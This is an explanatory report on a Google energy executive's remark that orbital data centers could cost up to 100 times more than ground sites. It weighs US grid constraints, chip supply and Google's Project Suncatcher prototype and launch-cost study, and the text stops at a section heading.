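# The Google energy chief's estimate that orbital data centers cost up to 100 times more

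## What Google's energy chief said and what an orbital data center is

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of linked satellites, that carries AI chips and powers them with its own solar panels. It would do the work of a data center on the ground without needing land or a grid connection. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a research effort on orbital data centers. In early 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million data-center satellites, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*

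Whether an orbital data center could ever pay for itself is disputed. In late October 2026, Amanda Peterson Corio, who runs data-center energy at Google, said one could cost up to 100 times as much as a data center on the ground. Her estimate circulated widely, partly because Google had put AI chips into orbit only weeks before.

### The remark

Corio was speaking at the WTF Summit, a conference for women in technology, media and finance that the technology news outlet The Information holds in Napa Valley, California. The Information listed her on the program as Google's "Global Head of Data Center Energy". Her job is to find power for the company's data centers on the ground, so she knows that side of the comparison firsthand. A separate research team under Travis Beals runs the satellite project.

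The Information's write-up of the talk, *Google Energy Chief*, opens by reporting that orbital facilities "could cost up to 100 times as much" as terrestrial ones, then quotes Corio directly: "Let's explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial." The figure of 100 is a reporter's paraphrase, both there and in TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*, the fullest of the later accounts, so any qualifications she attached to it on stage are not on record. The headline has "100 times more" where the article has "100 times as much", but the strict difference is about 1%, which hardly matters for an estimate this rough.

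The remark was probably made during the summit on Tuesday, October 27, or Wednesday, October 28, though many accounts place it in November. The Information's article, which was online by Sunday, November 1, dates the remark to "this week", which fits those two days. The error seems to come from outlets that copied the phrase after that week had ended. For instance, Free Press Journal's *Space-Based Data Centres Could Cost Up To 100 Times More* (2026) uses "this week" but was updated on Monday, November 2.

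Retellings changed other details besides the date. Free Press Journal says Corio called her own remark a "reality check", but in The Information that phrase is the reporter's. The Free Press Journal article also cites an outside expert whom the broadcaster NPR had interviewed about Google's satellite launch. The expert thought that orbit multiplies the cost and complexity of jobs such as servicing hardware by "a factor of 10, maybe 100". This is a different quantity from the one Corio estimated, though readers could easily think that two people had independently arrived at her number.

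界面's *谷歌高管：太空数据中心成本最高或为地面设施100倍* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet known in English as Jiemian, also attributes to her the point that maintenance and upgrades are harder in space. That is true, and she may well have said it, but neither the opening of The Information's article nor TechRadar's account includes it. The published wording also doesn't support applying the factor of 100 only to launching the equipment, because the sentence is about what data centers cost.

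No breakdown of the figure is public. The Information's full article is behind a paywall, and TechRadar's summary of it includes no cost model, though it relays several other points, chiefly Corio's view that permits and grid studies hold back US construction more than any shortage of power. No recording of the talk or explanatory statement from Google appears to be public either. The figure is therefore an executive's remark at a conference, and there is no sign that Google has adopted it as a company estimate.

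"Up to" makes 100 a ceiling. Corio's sentence would be true whether she had in mind a range from 3 to 100 or one from 80 to 100. Multiplying the price of a ground site by 100 therefore gives the worst case she named and doesn't show what she thought likely. The remark also doesn't specify which two things she was comparing. The ratio would be very large for a hand-built test satellite compared, watt for watt, with a mass-produced ground site, and much smaller for a fleet of thousands of identical satellites launched on cheaper rockets in the 2030s.

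### The parts of an orbital data center

A data center on the ground is a building full of servers, plus the equipment that keeps them powered, cool and connected. An orbital data center needs equipment for nearly all the same jobs.

| Job | On the ground | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Supply power | Grid connection, or generators on site | Solar panels |
| Cover interruptions | Batteries and diesel generators | Batteries |
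| Remove heat | Fans, chillers, water | Radiators |
| Connect the chips | Copper and fiber-optic cable | Cable inside a satellite, laser links between satellites |
| Reach the users | Fiber-optic cable | Radio or laser links to ground stations |
| Hold and protect the equipment | A building | The satellite's frame and shielding |
| Deal with failures | Technicians who swap parts | Spare chips, or a new satellite |

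People use the phrase "data center in space" for objects of very different sizes. Philip Johnston, cofounder of the orbital computing company Starcloud, concedes in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space* that the term causes confusion. His company's first satellite had five graphics processors, the type of chip that does most AI work, and about one kilowatt of power, roughly what a small electric heater draws. Johnston, who has a company to promote, defends the label on the grounds that the chips were of data-center grade. Bisnow's *Google, SpaceX In Talks To Launch Orbital Data Centers* describes Google's larger plan as a single data center whose computing is spread over a tightly knit array of satellites.

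The array has to be tight because of how the satellites exchange data. On the ground, thousands of chips working on one AI model exchange data constantly over fiber-optic cable. Satellites cannot trail cables, so they would use laser beams, and Gadget Review's *Google Launches Data Centers Into Space to Power AI’s Endless Hunger* also notes this substitution in Google's plan. A laser beam spreads as it travels. Once it is wider than the receiver, doubling the distance cuts the light that arrives to about a quarter, and less light means less data per second. Flying the satellites close together keeps the links fast but requires steering many objects in formation.

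Heat is the part that most often surprises people. Space is cold, but it is also empty, and a computer on Earth cools itself by handing its heat to air or water. A satellite has neither to spare. It must pump the heat from its chips out to flat panels, called radiators, which shed it as infrared light. For a surface of area $A$ at absolute temperature $T$, the power it gives off is

$$P = \varepsilon \sigma A T^4,$$

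where $\sigma$ is a constant of nature ($5.67 \times 10^{-8}$ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power) and $\varepsilon$, the emissivity, measures how well the surface radiates, with 1 as the maximum. Take an emissivity of 0.9 and a radiator at 300 kelvin, or about 27°C. Each side then sheds roughly 410 watts per square meter, and a panel that radiates from both sides sheds about 830. Because of the fourth power, a hotter radiator can be a good deal smaller: at 330 kelvin the same panel sheds about 1,200 watts per square meter. The chips have to be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow toward it, however, which limits how far a designer can push this. Real radiators also soak up some heat from the Sun and from the Earth below, so they need to be larger than the formula suggests.

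On Earth, a technician can replace a faulty chip, as Free Press Journal points out. The owner of a satellite hundreds of miles up has to include spares at launch, accept that the satellite loses capacity as it ages, or launch another one.

### The dawn-dusk orbit

The main attraction of space is sunlight, and how much a satellite gets depends on its orbit. A satellite in an ordinary low orbit, a few hundred miles up, circles the Earth in about an hour and a half and can spend around a third of that time in the Earth's shadow. It would need batteries big enough to run the chips through each period of shadow, about fifteen times a day, and extra solar panels to recharge them.

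Google's satellites are meant to avoid most of this by flying in what Forethought identifies as a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit. The orbit passes nearly over the poles and follows the line between the Earth's day and night sides, so it is always close to sunrise or sunset on the ground below. Seen from a satellite, the Sun stays off to one side and almost never sets.

The line between day and night turns through a full circle each year as the Earth goes around the Sun, so an orbit with a fixed orientation would drift off that line within weeks. But the Earth is slightly wider at the equator than at the poles, and the pull of the extra mass slowly swivels the plane of an orbit. If the orbit is tilted about 98 degrees from the equator, its plane swivels by just under one degree a day, or one full turn a year, so it stays on the line without the satellite burning fuel to keep it there. For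 part of the year, around one of the solstices, a satellite at these heights still dips into shadow for some minutes on each pass, so it needs batteries, though much smaller ones.

According to Semafor's *Google wants to build solar powered data centers in space*, a panel in Google's chosen orbit would receive up to eight times as much solar power in a year as one at a middle latitude on Earth. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,360 watts per square meter, which comes to some 11,900 kilowatt-hours per square meter over a year. A good mid-latitude site on the ground gets perhaps 1,500 kilowatt-hours per square meter, about an eighth as much, because of night, clouds, winter and the atmosphere.

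With eight times the sunlight per panel, an orbital data center needs about one eighth of the panel area that a solar-powered site on the ground would need for the same yearly energy, and far less battery storage. But the extra sunlight doesn't directly lower the price per square meter of panel, which is much higher for panels that have to survive a launch and years of radiation.

### How big a gigawatt is

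The industry measures large AI sites by the power they draw, usually in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. A gigawatt of compute means enough chips to draw that much power. Each chip and its share of the server takes one to two kilowatts, so that is between half a million and a million chips. Running all year, they would use about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes. The unit doesn't measure how much computing the chips do, which improves with each generation, but it is useful for comparing sites because power is hard for builders to get.

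Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, count 3.6 GW of terrestrial data centers under construction for the rocket company SpaceX. They put the company's 2027 target at about 13 GW, which they estimate roughly equals all the data-center capacity Google built between 1999 and 2026. The three write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells the industry model behind these counts.

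The satellites are far from this scale. Google's prototype has four TPUs, the company's own AI chips, but its panels generate only about one kilowatt, so it can run just one chip at a time. TechRadar notes that a single 1 GW campus draws about a million times as much. If a solar panel in orbit is 30 percent efficient, it yields about 410 watts per square meter. A gigawatt would then take close to 2.5 square kilometers of panels and about 1.2 square kilometers of two-sided radiators at 300 kelvin, before allowing for losses or aging. That area could be split among ten thousand 100-kilowatt satellites, but someone would still have to build and launch all of it.

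### Three kinds of cost

"Cost" can mean several things when people talk about data centers, and a ratio of 100 means something different for each.

IT cost is what the owner pays for servers, chips and networking gear. It is nearly the same on Earth and in orbit because the chips are much the same. Facility cost covers everything that houses, powers and cools this equipment. On Earth, that means land, a building, transformers, backup generators and cooling plant. In orbit, it means the satellite with its solar panels, batteries and radiators, plus the launch. Running cost is what the owner pays afterward. On Earth, much of it goes to electricity, staff and repairs. In orbit there is no electricity bill, since the owner has already paid for the panels, but someone still has to operate the satellites and their ground stations.

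To compare two sites fairly, analysts combine all three into a total cost of ownership, usually per chip per hour. Leaving out the cost of borrowing money, it is

$$\text{cost per chip-hour} = \frac{\text{IT cost} + \text{facility cost}}{\text{useful life in hours}} + \text{running cost per hour},$$

with the first two costs taken per chip. Useful life matters as much here as the purchase price, since equipment that lasts half as long costs twice as much per hour. There is also an asymmetry that the formula hides. A building on the ground can outlast several generations of chips, and its owner can pull out the old servers and install new ones. A satellite that nobody can service takes its panels and radiators with it when its chips are no longer worth running.

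Corio's reported sentence could refer to facility cost, the full price of construction, or total cost of ownership. The strength of her claim depends on which she meant. If chips cost about the same in both places and only the facility costs up to 100 times more, the total would be less than 100 times higher. For the total to be 100 times higher, the costs other than chips would have to be more than 100 times higher.

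## The argument for using Earth's options first

Corio's case for building on the ground doesn't depend on the 100-fold estimate. According to TechRadar, she argued that the United States has enough power and that the real bottlenecks are permits and interconnection studies, in which the grid operator reviews what it must build before a large new user can connect. Her advice to try the terrestrial options first implies that clearing or working around those obstacles costs far less than going to orbit, though she doesn't appear to have said so.

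If all of that is right, orbit is a bad buy at 100 times the cost, and even at five times. Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026) estimate in *To Boldly Go* that orbit costs a little over four times as much as Earth in 2026, with the same chips in both places. They write for SemiAnalysis, the research firm that also counted SpaceX's ground sites. Their estimate is far below Corio's ceiling, but the extra money would still pay for a lot of legal work, transformers and gas turbines on Earth.

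### Whether the US has enough power

The claim is easiest to defend when measured against annual electricity generation. US power plants generated about 4,400 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to a SpaceX filing that Nishball and colleagues quote. A gigawatt of compute running nonstop uses 8.76 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.2% of that total, so even 50 GW of new data centers would use about a tenth of it.

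A grid has to meet demand in its highest hour, usually on a very hot afternoon or a freezing morning, so some of its equipment sits idle for most of the year. A data center that cuts its draw at those times can often connect without requiring a new power plant. Utilities call this demand response, and Google's *Powering our data centers* reports that the company's US contracts include more than 1 GW of it.

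Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, told Latitude Media that when Google uses less power during a utility's worst week of the year, the utility no longer has to build for that week. Many data centers aim for 99.99% availability. Vahdat said his internal customers would very often accept 99%, or 3.65 days of downtime a year, if it got them much more computing capacity.

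Flexible demand is probably the best support for Corio's claim, but she has described the situation differently herself. In March, seven months before her talk, Corio (2026) wrote in *Supporting the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge* that energy was the country's "biggest constraint to growth" and that supply had to rise dramatically. The two statements are compatible if "enough power" means enough once companies have built and connected the plants and lines they are planning. Her claim then depends on the country's ability to issue permits and finish studies.

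Forecasts also weaken her argument. Nishball and colleagues track headroom, their term for the reliable supply left after a grid has covered its peak demand and required reserves. They estimate that headroom across the US regional markets fell from 70.2 GW in 2021 to 18.3 GW in 2025. They expect it to fall to 15.9 GW in 2026, turn negative in 2027 and reach a shortfall of about 40 GW by 2030.

Negative headroom means that planners expect demand to exceed dependable supply in the worst hours. That doesn't mean blackouts, but some new users will have to wait, bring their own power or agree to cut back. Forecasts of data center demand have a wide margin of error, but if these numbers are right, Corio's statement is narrowly true today and will be false from next year unless new supply or flexible demand fills the gap.

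### How long a connection takes

Marsden Hanna, Google's head of energy and sustainability policy, called grid congestion the company's biggest challenge for data center growth, according to *Google's biggest AI problem is the power grid* (Colman, 2026) in Politico. Utilities tell Google that connecting to the grid can take five years and sometimes ten. Nishball and colleagues put the wait at five to seven years for the US generally and roughly seven in Northern Virginia, a data center hub on the grid that PJM runs for much of the mid-Atlantic region.

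Part of the wait for a grid connection is for an engineering study. Engineers typically simulate the grid at peak demand with the new user added and an important line out of service. They identify which lines and transformers would overload, then list the upgrades needed and their cost. If an applicant ahead in the line drops out, some of those results no longer hold and the engineers may have to start again. After the study is finished, the upgrades still need permits and construction.

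The many speculative applications slow down the studies. Walton (2026), in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*, reported in June that data centers made up almost 90% of the Texas queue. At 438 GW, the queue was almost five times the record demand on the whole Texas grid, which is 91.1 GW, set on July 22.

Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026) reports that data centers accounted for 293 GW of the requests in the queue at Oncor, a utility that serves the Dallas area, at the end of September. Oncor's record peak demand is 33.3 GW. Nobody expects to build all of the requested projects, because developers often file for several sites when they mean to build on one, or file in the hope of selling their place in the queue.

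James Burke, who runs the power producer Vistra, told investors that developers' speculation had inflated queues across the country, especially in Texas (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). His remark is more credible because Vistra sells electricity and has little reason to understate demand.

Texas is now trying to separate the real projects from the rest. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request in August, and Patel (2026) reported in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that developers who don't disclose their owners and finances could lose access to the grid. Oncor submitted 45 GW to a new sorting process. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, conditionally accepted 24 GW as base load, 10 GW of which is already running, and assigned the other 21 GW to further study. The classifications hold only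 if the projects pass an audit this month.

Proposed power plants also have to wait to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counts about 2,061 GW of generation and storage in the queue, according to Nexithon Technologies. That is more than the combined capacity of all power plants now operating in the country. Developers built only 13% of the projects that applied between 2000 and 2020.

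These numbers partly support Corio's diagnosis, since a queue full of phantom projects is an administrative problem that regulators can fix without new construction. But Nishball and colleagues argue that even after discounting the speculative filings, a shortage of transmission lines and substations will limit the main markets for the next few years. A faster study would tell a developer sooner what is missing, but the missing infrastructure would still have to be built.

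Grid operators have started to change the process. In November, five of them filed reform plans with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study new power plants and large new users together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026), written for an association of corporate power buyers, argues that the combined queue would backfire by slowing down both groups.

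Colman describes a 400-page bipartisan Senate bill that would expand the federal role in siting transmission lines and make utilities use advanced transmission technology where they can. It would also create the first legally enforceable rules for making the industry pay for the energy infrastructure it relies on. Hanna said the bill would achieve many of Google's goals, but the company declined to endorse it, even though it blames permits for the delays.

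### What each source of supply costs

A company that can't wait for the grid has other ways to get power on Earth. Nishball and colleagues sort them into four layers, from easiest to hardest to reach. Their cost figures cover the facility but not the chips.

| Source of supply | Cost per megawatt | How much it could add | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | $12–15 million | Enough, with planned power plants, for about 106 GW of data centers worldwide by 2027 | Years of waiting |
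| Converted bitcoin mines and sites sold with power | $10–15 million | 8–10 GW in the near term | Few suitable sites |
| Behind-the-meter generation | $15–20 million | Tens of gigawatts a year by 2027 | Turbines and air permits |
| New factories for power equipment | Above $20 million | Depends on investment | Transformers, copper, skilled labor |

They compare this with the theory of peak oil. In the 1970s many people expected oil production to hit a geological ceiling, but rising prices made harder sources worth drilling. Data center power could follow the same path. Converted sites cost about as much as a grid connection or slightly less, but the two layers after them cost more, and there is no fixed date on which supply runs out. The comparison is more reassuring about quantity than about price, because they don't say how far costs would climb in the last layer, which a company that needs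 hundreds of gigawatts would have to use.

Behind-the-meter generation, power made on the data center's own site, is the most important of the four for Corio's argument because it skips most of the queue. Nishball and colleagues expect it to supply half of new AI capacity by 2028, up from less than 7% in 2025. The electricity costs roughly $110 to $170 per megawatt-hour, while grid power in major US markets can already reach about $150. Google and its partner Intersect have also taken this approach in the Texas Panhandle, where they launched a complex that pairs a data center with more than 1 GW of wind, solar, storage and gas (Patel, 2026, *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex in Texas Panhandle*).

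Hanna said Google builds its own power generation only when it has no other choice, and Vahdat described on-site generation mostly as a stopgap until the grid connection arrives. A site with its own plant has to provide all its own backup. The gas and diesel generators also pollute, anger neighbors and require air permits, so generating power on site doesn't avoid permitting altogether.

Better equipment can also free up existing supply. Advanced conductors are replacement wires that carry more current on the same towers, and they can up to double a line's capacity, according to Corio's March post. According to the same post, Google's data centers use 9% more power than their computers alone, against an industry average of 56%. A site that went from the average to Google's level could run about 43% more computing on the same connection. However, the average includes many old buildings, and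 new AI sites have much less to gain.

With all four layers included, Nishball and colleagues think global data center capacity outside China could rise from 89 GW in 2026 to as much as 338 GW in 2030. That count is optimistic because it includes sources nobody has identified yet. Martucci (2026) reported in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that Goldman Sachs recently predicted only 50% to 60% of planned capacity would come online. If the same share of this growth came online, the world outside China would still add roughly 125 to 150 GW by 2030. This is only a rough check, since the two forecasts may not count the same projects, but it doesn't suggest that Earth is about to run out of room, as SpaceX argues it will.

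Any fair comparison has to include the cost of delay. Nishball and colleagues calculate that getting a 200-megawatt site running six months early is worth $400 million to $500 million, or $4–5 million per megawatt for each year saved. At that rate, a seven-year wait would cost about $28–35 million per megawatt, more than the building itself. The high cost of waiting explains why companies pay extra to generate their own power.

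The same authors' figures imply that a facility in orbit would cost about $100 million per megawatt at 2026 prices, including launch. That is at least $80 million more than behind-the-meter generation. If each year of waiting costs a company $4–5 million per megawatt, going to orbit would have to save 16 to 20 years to justify the difference. Free sunlight changes this little, because a megawatt of electricity costs only about $1.3 million a year at $150 per megawatt-hour. So Corio's unstated step holds up well at present costs, provided that companies can pay to get past the obstacles.

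### Local opposition

Developers who can pay for turbines and batteries still can't always win a town council's approval. Opposition that blocks municipal permits has become a separate bottleneck, according to *'It's impossible to build without them'*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026). Corio blamed much of the local backlash on newer, less experienced developers, without naming any, and contrasted them with Google. According to TechRadar, she said Google prepays for grid upgrades over 15 to 20 years in more than nine states, posts restoration bonds, and has stopped using nondisclosure agreements with local governments.

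The long payments help protect a utility's other customers. The utility recovers the cost of a new substation over decades, and if the data center closes after five years, those customers can end up with the bill. A restoration bond similarly protects land, since it normally guarantees money to clear a site if the developer abandons it. Nondisclosure agreements had kept residents from learning who was behind a project, sometimes until it appeared on the agenda for a vote.

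Google gave up nondisclosure agreements after Microsoft, which announced its decision in March, according to Cooter (2026) in *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans*. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported Google's change on October 22 in the brief *谷歌停止在数据中心项目中使用保密协议* (2026), less than a week before Corio described the policy in her talk. Google's older agreements are still causing trouble. WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026) shows a Google contract with a county water authority in Georgia that had page after page blacked out.

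Whether Google pays its full share of grid costs is also in dispute. Corio's March post promised to cover all the electricity its data centers use and any new infrastructure costs "directly driven by our growth". The word "directly" is important. A local substation is fairly easy to trace to one data center, but a regional transmission line serves many users. An expert made this point to Paullin (2026) in *Are data centers really paying their share?*, an article about Google's deal with an Indiana utility. In October, several Senate Democrats released a report that criticized Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft and concluded that they don't cover the whole cost of the grid buildout.

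TechRadar objects to blaming newcomers because established firms such as Oracle have also met local resistance. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are all raising their financial offers to towns and regulators to win approval, according to The Information's *Why Amazon and Microsoft Are Taking Communities’ Side Against Utilities*. Google also has opponents. A man near Sand Springs, Oklahoma, told The Frontier he was worried about light and noise from a data center that Google plans to build nearby.

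Much depends on whether Corio is right that careless developers caused the backlash. If she is, better conduct and larger payments should reduce it, and her argument stands. If people object to data centers as such, better conduct won't be enough. *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, by the campaign group Public Citizen, reports that seven in ten Americans oppose AI data centers in their own communities. Opposition that widespread is hard to blame on a few inexperienced companies, though people often tell pollsters they oppose something in general and then accept a particular project with good terms.

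Local rules on data centers are multiplying. *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments from the Federation of American Scientists, reviewed 42 local ordinances and ballot measures and found that 33 had passed in 2026. The sample isn't exhaustive, and many such measures set conditions on noise or water without banning anything. According to a TechRadar headline, Amazon's cloud division is warning about 100 proposed outright bans. Proposed bans often fail, and a developer turned away by one county can try the next, so these restrictions don't yet amount to a national shortage of places to build. Corio's argument is still weakest on local restrictions, because they are the obstacle Google's money and engineers can do least about.

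### The chip shortage

A data center also needs chips, and Nishball and colleagues think chips have replaced power as the main limit on AI computing. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most leading AI chips. Nishball and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometer production lines in 2026 and about 86% in 2027. Memory is also scarce. AI's share of the world's production capacity for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, was 12% in 2023 and should reach roughly 70% by 2027, partly because the stacked memory in AI chips uses about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM.

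As long as chip production limits how much computing companies can add, satellites would mostly move computing to orbit without increasing the total, because a company that launches a chip can't also use it on Earth. They might even reduce the total, since an orbital data center needs spare chips to make up for the ones that nobody can repair.

Orbital data centers would add computing only if finished chips were sitting in warehouses for lack of power. That can happen to a company in a particular region, and Google's complaints about the grid suggest that it worries about this. Worldwide, though, Nishball and colleagues expect tens of gigawatts more data center capacity than chips to fill it over the next few years. That would also weaken Corio's argument, because if chips are the scarcest input, faster permits would help individual companies but add little to the total amount of AI computing.

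Chip supply is also slower to expand than power. A manufacturer has to build a clean room, install the tools and then qualify the process, and extra money does little to speed this up. Nishball and colleagues expect the constraint to ease around 2032 to 2034. Until then, most companies that want more computing would gain more from securing chips than from finding a new place to run them.

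## Google's own satellite tests and cost study

On October 1, 2026, less than four weeks before Corio's talk, Google sent four of its TPUs into orbit. The researchers behind the satellite don't consider orbital computing cheap today, but they think launch prices could fall enough by the mid-2030s to remove a major obstacle, and that the engineering has to start years before then.

Google announced the project on November 4, 2025, in *Meet Project Suncatcher*, which called it a "research moonshot" and compared it with the company's work on driverless cars and quantum computers. The comparison implies a long wait. *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025) reports that Google had by then spent about a decade on quantum computers and more than 15 years on driverless cars.

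### The design

Google researchers described the design in a paper published the same day, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025). They propose clusters of fairly small satellites. They decided against the single giant structures that others have suggested because people or robots would have to assemble them in orbit and they would have more trouble avoiding collisions.

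For a satellite cluster to perform like a data center on the ground, each laser link has to carry about 10 terabits per second. Commercial laser links carry between 1 and 100 gigabits per second, at least a hundred times less, because they work over thousands of kilometers and very little light arrives. A beam from 5,000 kilometers away delivers at most 1.6 microwatts, and the fast receivers in ground data centers need hundreds of microwatts. At 300 kilometers or less, enough light arrives to send 24 wavelengths down one beam at 400 gigabits per second each, or 9.6 terabits in total. Within about five kilometers, the beams are narrow enough to run several side by side. So far Google's team has sent 800 gigabits per second each way across a laboratory bench.

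Its example is a cluster of 81 satellites, all within a kilometer of the center, at an altitude of 650 kilometers. The distance between neighbors would vary between about 100 and 200 meters, a tighter formation than any satellite fleet has flown. Gravity would mostly keep the cluster in formation, because the satellites' orbits all have the same period and the cluster returns to its original shape after each one. The Earth's bulge would slowly distort the pattern, but the team's simulations suggest that correcting for this would take little fuel.

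Radiation wears chips out as the dose accumulates, and a single particle can flip a bit and corrupt a result. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put Trillium, Google's sixth-generation TPU, in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis, to measure both effects. They expect a shielded chip in this orbit to absorb 750 rad, a unit of radiation dose, over five years. The memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, but the accumulated dose caused no permanent failure even at 15,000 rad.

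Corrupted results are the bigger worry. Each chip made an undetected error about once every 17 rad, or nine times a year in orbit. For a chip that answers one request per second, that is roughly one bad answer in three million, which the team considers probably acceptable. Training a model is harder because thousands of chips contribute to one result. At the same rate, a run on 10,000 chips would have about ten undetected errors an hour, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave the consequences to further study. This complicates the case for the design, since large training runs are one of the main reasons to fly the satellites so close together.

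### The prototype

Google's hardware partner is Planet, which runs a fleet of Earth-imaging satellites. Planet described the original plan as launching two satellites by early 2027 to test the chips and the link between the satellites. Instead, a single satellite went up first. It flew on Transporter-18, a SpaceX mission carrying many customers' satellites, as Beals (2026) announced in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*.

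The satellite is the size of a refrigerator. Its one kilowatt of power can run only one chip at a time, and each run lasts about 20 minutes, according to *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a limit of 15 minutes, citing NPR, and attributes it to cooling. Heat pipes carry the chip's heat to radiators, but Google still has to switch the chip off to let it cool. A commercial satellite would have to run all its chips nearly nonstop, and the prototype can't show that this is possible.

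After about three weeks of checks, the team asked Gemma 4, one of Google's openly available language models, to write a haiku from the perspective of a TPU orbiting the Earth. They sent the request while the satellite passed over a ground station and received the poem as the satellite flew over Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. They then tried limericks and asked the satellite to report on its own systems.

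Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, called this the first AI response from a "data center class TPU in orbit". Only Google makes TPUs, so the claim doesn't cover other companies' chips. TechRadar points out that Starcloud put an Nvidia H100, also a data-center chip, into orbit a year earlier and was running AI models on it within weeks. Google's test showed that its own chips can also survive a launch and work in orbit, at least for short periods.

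The experiments should last about a year. Google wants to learn how the TPUs handle launch vibration, radiation and extreme temperatures. The heat results are likely to be the most useful, because the proton beam test could not reproduce cooling in a vacuum. The experiments will provide less information about silent errors. Even if one chip ran for 20 minutes on every orbit, the error rate from the beam test implies only about two silent errors in a year, too few to measure the rate well. A one-year mission also can't show whether the hardware will last five years, as the cost study assumes.

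Stanciuc reports that Google plans to launch two linked satellites in 2027 if the chips hold up. The satellites would generate more power and test the laser links.

### From launch price to yearly cost

None of these experiments measures cost. For that, Google has only published the calculation in the design paper, which its authors describe as a check on launch prices and not a full economic analysis. They start from the launch price and work out what it costs per year to have one kilowatt of solar power in orbit:

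$$\text{yearly launch cost per kilowatt} = \frac{\text{satellite mass} \times \text{launch price}}{\text{power} \times \text{useful life}}.$$

Their main example is the Starlink v2 mini, one of SpaceX's internet satellites. It weighs 575 kilograms and should last five years. SpaceX hasn't published how much power it generates, so the authors estimate 28 kilowatts from the apparent size of its panels. At $3,600 per kilogram, their figure for the launch price in 2025, one satellite costs about $2.1 million to launch. Spread over 28 kilowatts and five years, that is about $14,700 per kilowatt per year. At $200 per kilogram, the yearly cost falls to about $810 per kilowatt.

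Agüera y Arcas and colleagues repeated the calculation for three older designs:

| Satellite | Mass per kilowatt | Useful life | Yearly launch cost per kilowatt at $3,600/kg | Yearly launch cost per kilowatt at $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink v2 mini | 21 kg | 5 years | $14,700 | $810 |
| Starlink v1 | 37 kg | 5 years | $26,600 | $1,470 |
| OneWeb | 188 kg | 5 years | $135,800 | $7,500 |
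| Iridium | 430 kg | 12.5 years | $124,600 | $6,900 |

The costs differ so much mainly because OneWeb's and Iridium's engineers had no reason to maximize solar power. An orbital data center would need to generate at least as much power per kilogram as the newest Starlink satellite.

The paper uses the electricity bill as the cost on Earth. US data centers reportedly pay between 6 and 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, and each kilowatt of computing needs another 9% to 40% in power for cooling and other overhead. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that comes to between $570 and $3,000 per kilowatt. The Starlink figure of $810 falls within this range, so at $200 per kilogram, launching a kilowatt of solar power would cost about as much per year as buying a kilowatt on the ground.

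### When launch could cost $200 per kilogram

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then ask when launch might become that cheap. They find that SpaceX's price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubled, a pattern known as a learning curve. Solar panels have followed a similar curve for more than 40 years. If $P_0$ is the price once SpaceX has launched a total mass $M_0$, the price at a larger total $M$ is

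$$P = P_0 \times 0.8^{\log_2 (M/M_0)}.$$

Google's cost study starts from the debut of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, when the price was $1,800 per kilogram and SpaceX had launched a total of 400 metric tons. Reaching $200 per kilogram would take almost ten doublings of that total, or about 370,000 more tons. That is around 1,800 flights of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, if each carries 200 tons. At an average of 180 flights a year, SpaceX would reach the target by about 2035. If it launched roughly 70% less mass, the price would still fall to $300 per kilogram. A kilowatt in a Starlink-type satellite would then cost about $1,200 a year.

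As a cross-check, the authors estimate what a Starship launch would cost SpaceX itself. They get about $460 per kilogram if SpaceX uses each part only once, $60 if it uses each part ten times and $15 if it uses each part a hundred times. Fuel alone costs about $8 per kilogram. If SpaceX used each part ten times, the price would be below $250 per kilogram even if three quarters of it were profit.

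The 2035 date is much less certain than the arithmetic suggests. The paper's estimates of the learning rate range from 18% to 24%, depending on the data used. Reaching $200 from the same starting point would take about 100,000 tons at a 24% rate and about 860,000 tons at 18%.

The starting point is also questionable. Falcon Heavy first flew in 2018, and SpaceX has launched thousands of tons since. On this curve the price should already be below $1,000 per kilogram, but the authors' figure for Falcon 9, SpaceX's most-used rocket, was $3,600 in 2025. They say they are estimating what the underlying economics could support, not what SpaceX will charge. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an estimate of about $1,000 per kilogram by the investment firm ARK Invest, which supports their argument if it refers to SpaceX's own costs. But a company that wants to launch satellites has to pay SpaceX's price, and SpaceX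 has little competition to force it down.

The forecast is also partly circular. The authors doubt that launches can grow this fast without large satellite fleets from SpaceX's customers, and they name orbital computing as a possible source of that demand. At the Starlink satellite's mass per kilowatt, 370,000 tons of satellites would have about 18 gigawatts of power. Other cargo would make up part of that mass, but somebody may have to launch several gigawatts of orbital data centers at a loss before launch prices fall far enough that they might be profitable.

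### What the cost study leaves out

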